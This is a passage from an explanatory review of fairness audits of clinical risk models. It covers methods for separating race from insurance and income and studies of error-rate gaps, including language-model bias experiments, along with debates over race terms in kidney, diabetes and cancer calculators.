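With one factor and two categories, an auditor can adjust by hand. With dozens of inputs, some combinations contain only one or two patients. Pfohl and colleagues propose a method that uses weights instead. For a group a, it works as follows:

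1. Choose the factor to hold constant, V. This could be insurance, the model's inputs, the outcome or the risk score.
2. Estimate P(A = a | V), the probability that a patient with a given value of V belongs to group a.
3. Give every patient, of any race, this probability as a weight. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a.
4. Calculate the metric for the weighted population, Mₐ.
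5. Subtract it from the metric for group a: Tₐ = (metric in group a) − Mₐ.
6. Redraw the test patients many times to get a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, V doesn't fully explain the difference.

Suppose the insurance example has 100 positive cases from each group. Of the 80 cases on Medicaid, 60 belong to group A, so every Medicaid case gets a weight of 60/80, or 0.75. Of the 120 with private insurance, 40 belong to group A, so every privately insured case gets a weight of 40/120, or one-third. The weights add up to 60 for Medicaid and 40 for private insurance, which matches group A's insurance mix. If race makes no difference within insurance types, the weighted FNR is 32%, the same as group A's, and T is zero.

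With the extra 5-point gap, the weighted FNR is 34.9% and group A's is 37%, so T is about 2 points. T is smaller than 5 because the weighted population includes group A's patients. T is therefore a good test of whether a gap remains, but it understates the gap between two groups.

An auditor can recover the full 5 points by weighting only group B's patients to match group A. Each of group B's 20 Medicaid cases counts three times, and each of its 80 private cases counts half. But if group B had only 2 Medicaid cases, each would have to count 30 times, and a single missed patient could change the result greatly. For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues prefer weights that never exceed 1.

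The meaning of the test depends on which variables, V, are held constant. Holding the risk score constant tests for equal calibration. If the model doesn't use race, holding its inputs constant tests whether race still helps predict the outcome among patients with the same inputs. In the Californian census data, inputs such as age and education explained racial differences in performance fairly well in predicting income, but generally not in predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

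A model can be flawed even when the weighted comparison shows no remaining racial gap. Suppose it misses 40% of Medicaid cases because developers trained it almost entirely on privately insured patients. Insurance would then explain the racial gap, but the errors would still come from how the model was trained. The comparison can also be invalid when the data leave people out, such as those who never reached the hospital.

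### Lung-cancer screening

The largest racial gap in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) remained after the researchers looked for other explanations. They tested three models on 5,911 chest CT scans from a US trial that screened heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. Venkadesh21 and Sybil are neural networks. Venkadesh21 examines suspicious spots called nodules, while Sybil examines the whole scan. PanCan2b is a formula based on the patient's characteristics and the nodule's appearance.

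With each model's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of all scans without cancer, Venkadesh21 missed 61% of cancers in Black participants and 31% in White participants. Sybil missed 57% and 41%, and PanCan2b missed 64% and 62%. The three models analyzed the same scans, so the participants' circumstances alone can't account for the difference between Venkadesh21's gap of 30 percentage points and PanCan2b's gap of 2. However, PanCan2b's gap was small because it missed most cancers in both groups.

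Only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, and Venkadesh21 detected cancer in 11 of them (39%). The 95% confidence interval for that share, 23% to 59%, is still entirely below the interval for White participants, 65% to 73%. At a lower threshold, which detected 90% of all cancers, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points and the intervals overlapped.

Gaur and colleagues tested for confounding by the ten clinical factors that differed most between Black and White participants, such as smoking and high blood pressure. They split the participants by one factor at a time, and if the gap persisted in either subgroup, they concluded that the factor didn't explain it. This test is too strict, because it would exclude a factor that explained half of the gap.

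The published counts allow a better estimate for high blood pressure. Among participants with cancer, people diagnosed with high blood pressure accounted for 57% of scans from Black participants and 37% of scans from White participants. Among White participants, Venkadesh21 caught about 65% of cancers in people with high blood pressure and 71% in people without it. The higher rate of high blood pressure among Black participants therefore explains only about 1 point of the 30-point gap (a 20-point difference in prevalence times a 6-point difference in detection, or 0.20 × 6).

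But the gap differed greatly by blood pressure. The model caught 3 of 16 cancers in Black participants with high blood pressure. Judging from the figures, it caught 8 of 12 in Black participants without it, close to the rate for White participants. This pattern has no obvious medical explanation, and with so few cancers it could easily be chance.

The trial recorded education but not income. Venkadesh21 caught 68% of cancers both in people who had finished high school and in those who hadn't, so education is unlikely to explain the racial gap. Education mattered more for false alarms. At the lower threshold, the model wrongly flagged 45% of cancer-free scans from people who hadn't finished high school and 33% of those from people who had. Black participants had slightly fewer false alarms than White participants (27% against 34%). In this model, the education gap is clearly distinct from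 the racial gap, because the two appear in different metrics.

Gaur and colleagues call the racial gap unfair and suspect that the model learned from too few Black patients, whose scans made up about 3% of the test data. That is plausible, but the tests covered only clinical factors, one at a time, so they don't show whether income or access to care contributed.

### Race and neighborhood in one health system

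A much larger study measured both race and neighborhood but did not combine them. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, audited a model that predicts whether a patient will have an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay within a year. UC Davis Health uses the model to offer patients help from care managers. The audit covered 114,311 patients and ranked their neighborhoods by the Healthy Places Index, a Californian measure of how well local conditions support health.

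| Group | Hospitalized within a year | FNR for hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.9% | 0.49 |
| White | 4.4% | 0.61 |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 0.65 |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 0.70 |
| Least healthy quarter of neighborhoods | 6.9% | 0.54 |
| Healthiest quarter of neighborhoods | 3.0% | 0.73 |

Black patients had a lower FNR than White patients, and patients in the least healthy neighborhoods had a lower FNR than those in the healthiest. If more Black patients live in less healthy neighborhoods, some of the racial gap must come from where they live. But neighborhood probably can't explain all of it. If the FNR depended only on the neighborhood quarter, no racial group could have an FNR below 0.54, the lowest rate for any quarter. Black patients' FNR was 0.49, which leaves at least 5 points of the 12-point gap between Black and White patients unexplained. This isn't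 certain, because the confidence intervals for 0.49 and 0.54 overlap slightly.

The calibration results show a disparity in the opposite direction, as the model understated risk for the patients it flagged most often. Among patients with similar predicted risks, the odds of hospitalization were about 14% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and about 19% higher in the least healthy neighborhoods than in the healthiest. These two differences may largely overlap, or they may add up for a Black patient in a poor neighborhood.

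This could have been tested with the study's data, which included 550 hospitalized Black patients. If they were spread evenly over the four quarters, each quarter would have about 140, enough to estimate a false negative rate with a standard error of about 4 points. That isn't precise enough to detect small differences, but it would show whether a 12-point gap disappears among patients in the same quarter.

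The analysis also excluded 31,470 patients whose records lacked race, gender, neighborhood or a risk score. Neighborhood was missing when the health system had no address on file, so the excluded patients may include people without a stable home, for whom access probably matters most.

Other studies measure race by neighborhood, which makes it even harder to separate from housing or income. *Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio* tests models that estimate child hospitalization risk at every residential address in the city. In one model, the FNR differed by 0.14 between the blocks with the largest and smallest shares of White residents. Housing also differed, with single-family homes making up 78% of addresses in the Whitest quarter of blocks and 61% in the least White quarter.

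Housing type could therefore confound the comparison, but only weakly. If the same shares apply to the addresses where children were hospitalized, the false-negative rate would have to differ by about 0.8 between single-family homes and other housing to produce a gap of 0.14. Income could still explain more, because housing type is only a rough measure of it.

### Poorer children and missing records

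The childhood-asthma study by Juhn and colleagues, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, suggests one way access affects predictions. The researchers measured socioeconomic status with an index based on each family's own home rather than a neighborhood average. The index combines the home's value, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, all taken from property records, so two families in the same zip code can have very different scores.

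The study tested two models that predict whether a child will have an asthma attack within a year. Among children who had an attack, the simpler model missed 5 of the 8 in the poorest quarter and 12 of the 29 others. In the same test group, 8 of 15 poorer children had no recorded asthma severity, compared with 23 of 92 others. A child who rarely sees a doctor has fewer entries in the medical record, so the model has less information to use.

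Juhn and colleagues suggest that the missing information caused the extra errors, but they didn't test this. A direct test would compare poorer and better-off children whose records are equally complete. If the gap disappeared, better record-keeping or easier access to appointments would be a more promising remedy than a new formula.

Whether socioeconomic status mattered more than race depends on the model. For the simpler model, the ratio of average error rates was 1.35 by status and 1.23 between children of color and White children. For the more complex model, the ratio by status was 1.25. Its racial ratio is 1.04 in the study's text, but the error rates in the study's table imply 1.48, which would make the racial gap larger. Neither ranking is reliable because the test group included only 15 poorer children.

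A 2026 study of dementia models, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, reports a similar pattern in adults. The models had higher error rates for patients of lower socioeconomic status in both patient groups, except for one type of model in one group. The housing-based index showed finer differences between patients than an area-based measure did. Better-off patients greatly outnumbered poorer ones in the data, so a shortage of training examples from poorer patients is another possible cause of the gap.

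### Changing only the race or income on a case

Experiments can separate the effects of race and income more clearly than patient records can. Researchers write a description of a patient, change only the stated race or income, and compare the model's recommendations. Since the symptoms and test results are identical, any consistent difference must come from the changed words. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities* notes that earlier researchers tested doctors in the same way, by randomly assigning a race to fictitious patients and comparing the diagnoses.

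 The same commentary adds that some researchers still find it unclear what kind of discrimination such a test measures.

Language models are easy to test this way because they read ordinary text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest such experiment, by Omar and colleagues (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social characteristics, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. These patterns held for all nine models and after a correction for the number of tests.

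Changing only a patient's race or income can therefore change the recommendation. These changes don't always mean less care, since the models sent Black patients to urgent care more often. But clinically identical cases should get the same advice, so when the recommendations differ, at least one is wrong.

Researchers have studied similar questions in other settings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese language models and found biases linked to sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but fewer linked to education. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, examined advice on simulated stomach and bowel cases, and *Same child, different risk* (2026) examined how models explain childhood obesity. The obesity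 study also cites Omiye and colleagues, who found that four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. A model that has learned such claims can respond to race itself as well as to the poverty it associates with race.

If a case states the patient's race but not their income, the model may infer that a Black patient is poor, and part of the apparent effect of race would then be an effect of income. Researchers can avoid this by stating both and pairing every race with every income level.

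A more basic limit is that identical cases leave out the ways real patients' records differ. In the insurance example, this kind of experiment could detect the 5-point gap within each insurance type if the model reacted to race directly, but it could not detect the other 8 points. Changing the race on a record has no effect on a readmission score that doesn't use race, however large the gap in the score's error rates. Even the waiting-time model, which received ethnicity, made the same share of errors when researchers changed only that entry.

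### Whether to adjust at all

Adjusting for income makes sense if income is a confounder, meaning that it is associated with race and affects the model's errors but isn't itself a result of how society treats people of that race. Adjusting is more questionable if income is part of the pathway from race to the errors. For example, employers might turn down a qualified Black applicant because of race. The applicant then takes a job without insurance, sees doctors less often and ends up with a sparse medical record, which leads a model to make a poor prediction. Adjusting for insurance would remove this patient's disadvantage from the racial gap, even though racism caused it.

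*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes Kaufman and Cooper's argument that, in a racially stratified society, a person's measured social and physical circumstances all come after race. On this view, adjusting for them removes part of what researchers set out to measure. The review also explains that if researchers measure income badly or leave out wealth, some of the effect of poverty remains in the adjusted gap and looks like an effect of race. The same adjusted gap can therefore understate racism's total effect and overstate what race adds among people who are equally well off.

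Timing helps distinguish a confounder from a pathway. Parents' income at a patient's birth can reflect earlier history that also affects the patient's health, so it may act as a confounder. The patient's income at 50 also reflects 30 years of hiring, pay and promotion, so it is more likely to be part of the pathway. Hospital audits nearly always use current insurance or a current address, so they mostly adjust for variables on the pathway.

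VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a way to interpret such analyses without imagining a change in anyone's race. The unadjusted gap describes the whole disparity. The adjusted gap estimates how much would remain if the groups had the same distribution of income or insurance, and the difference between the two estimates how much of the disparity equalizing these circumstances would remove. The meaning of the adjusted gap depends on whether researchers measured socioeconomic status early or late in life. This interpretation requires that nothing else important differs between the groups, but it lets researchers ask what to change instead of disputing the "true" effect of race.

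A hospital needs that breakdown to choose a remedy. In the version of the example with a 13-point gap, the model misses 37% of group A's positive cases and 24% of group B's.

| Change to the model | Group A's FNR | Group B's FNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 24% | 13 points |
| Remove the racial gap within each insurance type | 32% | 24% | 8 points |
| Make it as accurate for Medicaid patients as for private patients | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

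Improving predictions for Medicaid patients narrows the racial gap more than concentrating on race would, and it catches more patients in both groups. A hospital that knew only the raw gap might have concentrated on race instead. But a hospital that reported only the adjusted gap of 5 points would have hidden most of the harm to group A, whose missed patients go without help whether or not insurance explains why the model missed them. An audit should therefore publish both gaps. If the adjusted gap is zero, the hospital still has reason to work on insurance or access.

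### Data that would settle the question

The most important missing item is each patient's own household income. Medicaid enrollment is a poor substitute because it puts everyone below an eligibility limit into one category and doesn't capture income differences above it. Neighborhood is not a substitute either, because the review of models for low-income patients cites evidence that household income and neighborhood are each related to illness independently of the other. Adjusting for one therefore doesn't remove the effect of the other. Hospitals could ask patients about income, link their records to surveys that collect it, or use a housing-based index like the one in the asthma study.

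Insurance history would be more informative than insurance on the day of the visit. A patient who joined Medicaid last month after five years without coverage is in the same category as one who has had it for ten years, but probably has far more gaps in their record. Travel time to a clinic, missed appointments and whether the patient has a regular doctor would measure access more directly. The data should also identify the hospital, since racial gaps in readmission models varied widely between hospitals.

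Even with all of these measurements, some combinations would contain few patients. Two racial groups, three income levels, three insurance types and two categories of distance make 36 combinations. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap between two combinations that differ only by race takes about 1,000 positive cases in each, or 36,000 in total, and more if patients are unevenly spread. Estimating an adjusted average gap takes far fewer, but the average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If the data include almost no high-income Black patients or uninsured White patients, no statistical method can supply the missing comparison.

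Datasets of this size already exist, such as the Maryland readmission records, but those lack individual incomes. Researchers can also hold insurance roughly constant by studying only Medicaid patients. One model in the review used records from 14.2 million of them. Among children on Medicaid, Virginia's billing list still classified a larger share of Black children's emergency visits than of White children's as nonemergent, so a difference between public and private insurance can't explain that gap. Comparing error rates among Medicaid patients with similar household incomes would show how much of a racial gap remains.

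## What happens when a model is given the patient's race

Hospitals rarely record patients' income or access to care, but they nearly always record race. Developers can use race as a rough stand-in for factors associated with it, as many medical calculators do. The three explanations of racial gaps predict different results when a developer adds race to a model's inputs.

| Cause of the gap | Likely effect of adding race |
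|---|---|
| The model fits one group poorly | Predictions improve for that group, because the model can fit it separately |
| The records understate one group's illness | Predictions of real need can get worse for that group, because the model reproduces the understatement |
| The groups differ in real risk | Calibration improves, but the gaps in FNR and FPR may widen |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose patients in two equally large groups have the same recorded features and the same true risk, 20%. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A race-unaware model predicts a 15% risk for everyone, while a race-aware model predicts 18% for group A and 12% for group B. At a threshold of 14%, the race-unaware model flags everyone and the race-aware model flags only group A. An auditor with the same records would still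 prefer the race-aware model, because it is better calibrated on those records.

The commercial score that predicted costs did not use race. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, so adding race would probably have lowered Black patients' scores further.

### The case for leaving race out

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) makes the best-known argument for removing race from prediction models. It lists calculators from across medicine that change their result with the patient's race. An American Heart Association score for patients in hospital with heart failure adds three points for anyone who isn't Black. More points mean a higher estimated risk of death and a stronger case for specialist care, so the score could direct care away from Black patients. A heart surgery calculator instead gives Black patients a higher estimated risk, which could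 also reduce their care by steering them away from surgery. Changing a low-risk patient's race from White to Black raises the estimated risk of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586%.

Vyas and colleagues accept that the developers' logic was defensible, since race did correlate with the outcomes in their data, but they object that a correlation doesn't show what race is a proxy for. A race term might make sense if it captured genetic differences, but people differ more genetically within racial groups than between them. Vyas and colleagues think the correlations more often reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. A calculator that includes these effects may lead doctors to treat an injustice as a fixed fact about the patient. The authors still want researchers to record and study race. Before using it in a calculator, they would ask whether the evidence is robust,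 whether a plausible mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or increase inequity.

Some race terms fail the first of these tests. A score for kidney stones gave three of its 13 points for not being Black, but a later study in other patients found that race didn't predict stones.

The heart-failure score may have a subtler fault. In their review, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues note that Black patients in the score's training data died less often than other patients, possibly because of how patients were admitted. Patients who had already seen a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to get into its cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients who got in may therefore have been unusually healthy and well cared for, in which case the score could understate the risk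 of Black patients at a hospital that serves mostly poor people. But the researchers also warn against assuming that the score is wrong, because patients who aren't Black may really have had the higher risk.

Defenders of race-aware models correctly reply that a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Umbrellas on the street, for example, help predict wet pavements without causing them. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski treats race as one more observable feature that may help predict illness. But the correlation between race and illness has to hold among the patients who will use the calculator, and developers can better judge whether it will if they know what produced it.

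### The kidney-function equation

The longest dispute concerns the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring the rate directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than White participants with the same kidney function. The developers therefore multiplied the result for Black patients by a constant, 1.210 in an equation called MDRD and 1.159 in its successor, CKD-EPI:

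eGFR for a Black patient = 1.159 × eGFR for any other patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level

A higher eGFR means healthier kidneys. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for three months, and patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when it falls to 20. A Black patient whose eGFR is 55 without the race term has a result of 64 with it, and may get no diagnosis. Another whose eGFR is 18 without the term would go up to 21 and could not yet accumulate waiting time. With the race term, a Black patient's result reaches 20 only when the unadjusted figure has fallen to 17.3. If kidney function declines by 3 points a year, the term delays the start of waiting time by 11 months.

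Delays like this matter because kidneys are scarce. According to the review by Coots and colleagues, the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021, and more than half of the people on the waiting list were expected to die or leave it before getting one.

Developers had partly attributed the higher creatinine to the claim that Black people are more muscular. Vyas and colleagues cite analyses that cast doubt on this, and argue that while the cause is uncertain, doctors should favor the practice that may reduce inequity. Black Americans already have higher rates of kidney failure. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) adds that the original studies didn't account for other influences on creatinine, such as diet. It also reports that Black patients are often diagnosed late, which makes them less likely to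 reach the transplant list.

Many hospitals responded by giving every patient the result for "White/other". This slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology removed race from the recommended calculation. In January 2023, the network that runs the national transplant list began requiring hospitals to find Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old equations, and to credit them with the lost time.

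In their review, Coots and colleagues defend the old equations' accuracy. The equations' developers added the race term so that estimates would match measured kidney function in both groups, and dropping it without other changes makes Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore be wrong, which can lead to needless treatment. Coots and colleagues suggest policymakers who want more Black patients to receive kidneys should say so openly and change the allocation rules, instead of relying on an underestimate of kidney function.

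The national system has changed its rules before. In 2014, it began counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis if that came before listing. Black patients had often spent longer on dialysis before joining the list, so they stood to gain most. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that the gap between Black and White patients' rates of joining the list then narrowed, although rates fell in every group.

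Researchers have since resolved part of the argument about accuracy by developing an equation that adds cystatin C, a protein in the blood that also indicates how well the kidneys filter. Its estimates are approximately calibrated for Black patients and others without using race, so hospitals that run the extra blood test no longer have to choose between a race term and a systematic error.

### Diabetes risk without race

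Diabetes is a case where the label is good and no such replacement is available. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also fitted their diabetes model without race to the national survey, using the fuller label that includes blood tests.

Without race, the model understated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic adults and overstated it for White adults. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, although nearly 2% of Asian patients with this score had diabetes. It gave a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, although the rate among similar White patients was 1.3%. Since the screening threshold is 1.5%, the model made the wrong recommendation for both. Overall, the model without race did not recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and recommended it for about 9% of White patients who could expect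 to be worse off with it.

Income and insurance don't seem to explain this difference. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) added ten inputs to a race-unaware model, including income, insurance, food security, waist size and whether close relatives had diabetes. The predictions were still miscalibrated by race. The survey asks people about their own household circumstances, so this is a better test than one that uses zip codes. It can't rule out influences that the survey measures badly or not at all, such as diet.

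The result could change with a different label. Coots and colleagues warn in their review that a model trained only on doctors' diagnoses could understate risk in groups with less access to care. Suppose that, at some age and BMI, 2% of Asian adults and 1.3% of White adults have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 60% of the Asian cases and 80% of the White cases. The records would then show rates of 1.2% and 1.04%. Adding race would raise the Asian patients' predicted risk, but only to 1.2%, which is still too low for them to be screened. If doctors had diagnosed fewer than 52% of the Asian cases, adding race would lower the Asian patients' predicted risk below the White patients'. The model's race term can reflect both a real difference in risk and a biased label, and the model's output shows only their combined effect.

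### Cancer recurrence in 4,230 patients

Adding race to a model can improve calibration but widen a gap in error rates. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. Its models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The threshold was a risk of 5%, set low because a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unneeded test. The race-aware model in the table also let the effect of race vary with the cancer's stage.

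| Group | Cancer returned | FNR without race | FNR with race | FPR without race | FPR with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Gap, highest minus lowest | | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |

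Without race, the model missed more recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. It was also badly calibrated for Black patients, with predictions too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race corrected most of this. It also raised predicted risks in the groups where cancer returned more often, so the model flagged more patients in those groups, both correctly and incorrectly.

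Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The evidence that the FNR gap shrank is weak, though, because the confidence intervals for the two gaps, 8.9 and 7.6 points, overlap almost entirely. Only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the drop in their FNR from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people. The evidence that the FPR gap widened is much stronger. Whether that matters depends on the harm done by an unneeded test, which Khor and colleagues consider small in this case.

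The study also calculated net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible. Adding race lowered it slightly overall, from 65.4% to 64.6%. It rose for Asian and Hispanic patients but fell for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everyone had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than either model. The study gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so small differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that race made the model more useful overall.

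Training a separate model for each group shrank the FNR gap further, to 1.2 points, and widened the FPR gap further, to 24.1 points. The AUC fell in every group, probably because each model had too few patients to learn from.

### Race as a correction for missing family history

Race can also help when an input is less reliable for one group. Doctors ask about relatives with cancer to judge a patient's risk, but "no family history" may mean only that the patient didn't know or that nobody asked. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested this on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Most had joined the study through community health centers.

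Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than White participants over ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%). Yet a smaller share of them reported a relative who had it (5.9% vs. 8.4%), and a larger share said they didn't know (7.2% vs. 4.4%). A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants, but with no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

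A race-unaware model has to use one figure for everyone, in this case 1.26, which is too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-aware model used 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It was better calibrated for both groups, although the AUC barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A hospital that screened this half would therefore offer more places to Black patients if its model used race, whereas critics of race terms usually fear that it would offer fewer.

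Poor family-history data can't explain most of the rise in the Black share, though Zink and colleagues attribute the results partly to it. Letting the effect of family history differ by race lowers the scores of Black participants who reported one. The rise must therefore come from the model's other race term, which gives Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. If a family history raises the odds equally for Black and White participants, nearly half of these Black participants would need to have an unreported one to account for the whole difference, which is implausible. Zink and colleagues also suggest differences in screening, access to care and environment as causes.

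The study therefore supports two explanations. The model relied on an input that worked badly for Black participants, and Black participants also had a higher risk for other reasons. The results held when the researchers added education, household income and insurance.

### A Medicaid model refitted without race

Sometimes inputs other than race contribute most to a model's predictions. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) used a sample of 10 million Medicaid patients from 26 states and Washington, DC, to predict emergency visits and hospital stays that good primary care might have prevented. Outreach programs could use the predictions to offer people a regular doctor. The inputs included race, past care, trends in each patient's use of care, and conditions in the patient's county, such as air quality.

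Of the patients who went on to have such a visit, the best model flagged 9.7% of Black patients, 8.9% of White patients and 6.5% of Hispanic patients. The FNRs were all above 90% because the model flagged very few people. When the researchers refitted the model without race, it flagged a smaller share of these Black patients, but still a larger share than of the White patients. The FPR didn't change.

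Patel and colleagues expected that removing race might make the model underestimate minority patients' risk, and the result for Black patients partly supports this. But including race was not the reason Black patients had a lower FNR than White patients. The researchers attribute the lower FNR to the other inputs and the modeling method, which could capture combinations such as poor air quality and lung disease. The label probably mattered too. Standard Medicaid models predict cost, which tends to understate Black patients' needs, and the standard cost model in this study predicted costs that were too low for Black patients and too high for White patients. But a label based on avoidable visits is also biased, because it misses people who need care but never go to a hospital.

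### Why better predictions can bring small benefits

Adding race to a model can change every patient's predicted risk while changing very few patients' care. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, explain this by measuring what patients gain from a changed decision. If treating a true case brings a benefit of 1 and treating anyone carries a burden of c, the earlier formula for a single threshold gives a patient with risk r an average gain of r − c from treatment, so the best threshold is c. Treatment brings no average gain to a patient exactly at the threshold. When a model leads to the wrong decision for a patient, the average loss is the distance between the patient's true risk and the threshold. Adding race mostly changes decisions for patients close to the threshold, so the loss from leaving it out is usually small.

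The two diabetes patients show how small the losses are. The 2023 diabetes paper sets the benefit of detecting the disease at 70 times the cost of a screening test, so a test is worthwhile if the patient's risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. The Asian patient, with a true risk of 2%, misses a test with a net benefit of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times its cost. The White patient, with a risk of 1.3%, has a needless test and loses 1 − 70 × 0.013 = 0.09 times its cost. If a test costs $100, including time off work, the losses are $40 and $9. A patient with a 10% risk would lose $600 by missing the test, but would get it under either model.

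Across the survey, 84% of Asian adults, 93% of White adults, 96% of Hispanic adults and 97% of Black adults received the same recommendation whether or not the model included race. Adding race produced an average gain worth about $1.50 per person. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian adults and close to zero for Black and Hispanic adults.

The 2025 paper repeated the analysis for three other diseases. One unit of net benefit in the table is the benefit of treating one person who has the disease, after subtracting the harm of treating people who don't.

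| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke: statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer: CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. Even small gains add up over a whole country, though. At a gain of 2.0 units per 10,000 people, offering statins to 50 million adults using a race-aware model would bring 10,000 extra units.

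The argument depends on the hospital setting the threshold where benefits equal costs. When treatment is scarce, the threshold depends on supply and can be much higher. Suppose there are only enough statins for people whose risk is above 12%. A patient with a 12% risk who misses out loses 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045, nine times as much as a patient with an 8% risk loses under the usual 7.5% threshold. Adding race would then give Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 on top of the 533 they gain without it, because some statins would go to higher-risk Black patients instead of lower-risk patients from other groups. A hospital that rations places in a care program should therefore think harder about race than a doctor who advises patients about a test that anyone can have.

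Coots and colleagues list several limits. They treated the race-aware models as correct, so the analysis can't detect cases where race makes predictions worse. If the label is biased, adding race may increase the bias. They made their race-unaware predictions by averaging each patient's predictions across the racial categories, weighted by how common each race is among similar patients. A developer who built a new model could include better substitutes for race and would probably lose even less by omitting it. But race would matter more if some groups benefit more than others from treatment.

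### Stigma, crude categories and better measures

If adding race brings little benefit, modest harms may outweigh it. Critics worry that including race encourages doctors and patients to think of races as biologically distinct, adds to stigma and reduces trust in the health system. Nobody has estimated these harms in a way that allows comparison with the benefit of $1.50 per person. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes how Manski and coauthors questioned four common arguments for removing race: that it is a social concept, that nobody has shown it to cause the illness, that its use may worsen inequities, and that its use offends many people. Manski suggests that some people who dislike the use of race may still accept it for a large enough gain in health. Researchers could tell patients the size of the gain and ask whether they would accept the use of race.

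The objection that racial categories are crude is harder to answer. Vyas and colleagues ask whether the kidney equation's race term should apply to a patient with a White mother and a Black father, and whether a birth calculator should subtract twice for a Dominican woman who identifies as both Black and Hispanic. The guidelines didn't cover either case. A US calculator for bone fractures gives no estimate for Native American or multiracial patients. Even a term that is right for a group on average can be wrong for many people in it, as the differences among Asian groups in the Boston emergency department suggest. Terms for age or BMI can be wrong for individuals too, but age and BMI have clear definitions and don't depend on which boxes a form provides.

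A direct measure of whatever race stands for would avoid both problems. The birth calculator estimates whether a woman who has had a cesarean can give birth vaginally next time, and it used to lower the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. Its developers had found that marital status and insurance also predicted success, but left them out. In 2021 they replaced race with a history of chronic high blood pressure, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues say explains the difference in risk. The new version is about as accurate overall as the old one. But the developers didn't report its accuracy for each racial group, so they haven't shown that blood pressure fully replaces race.

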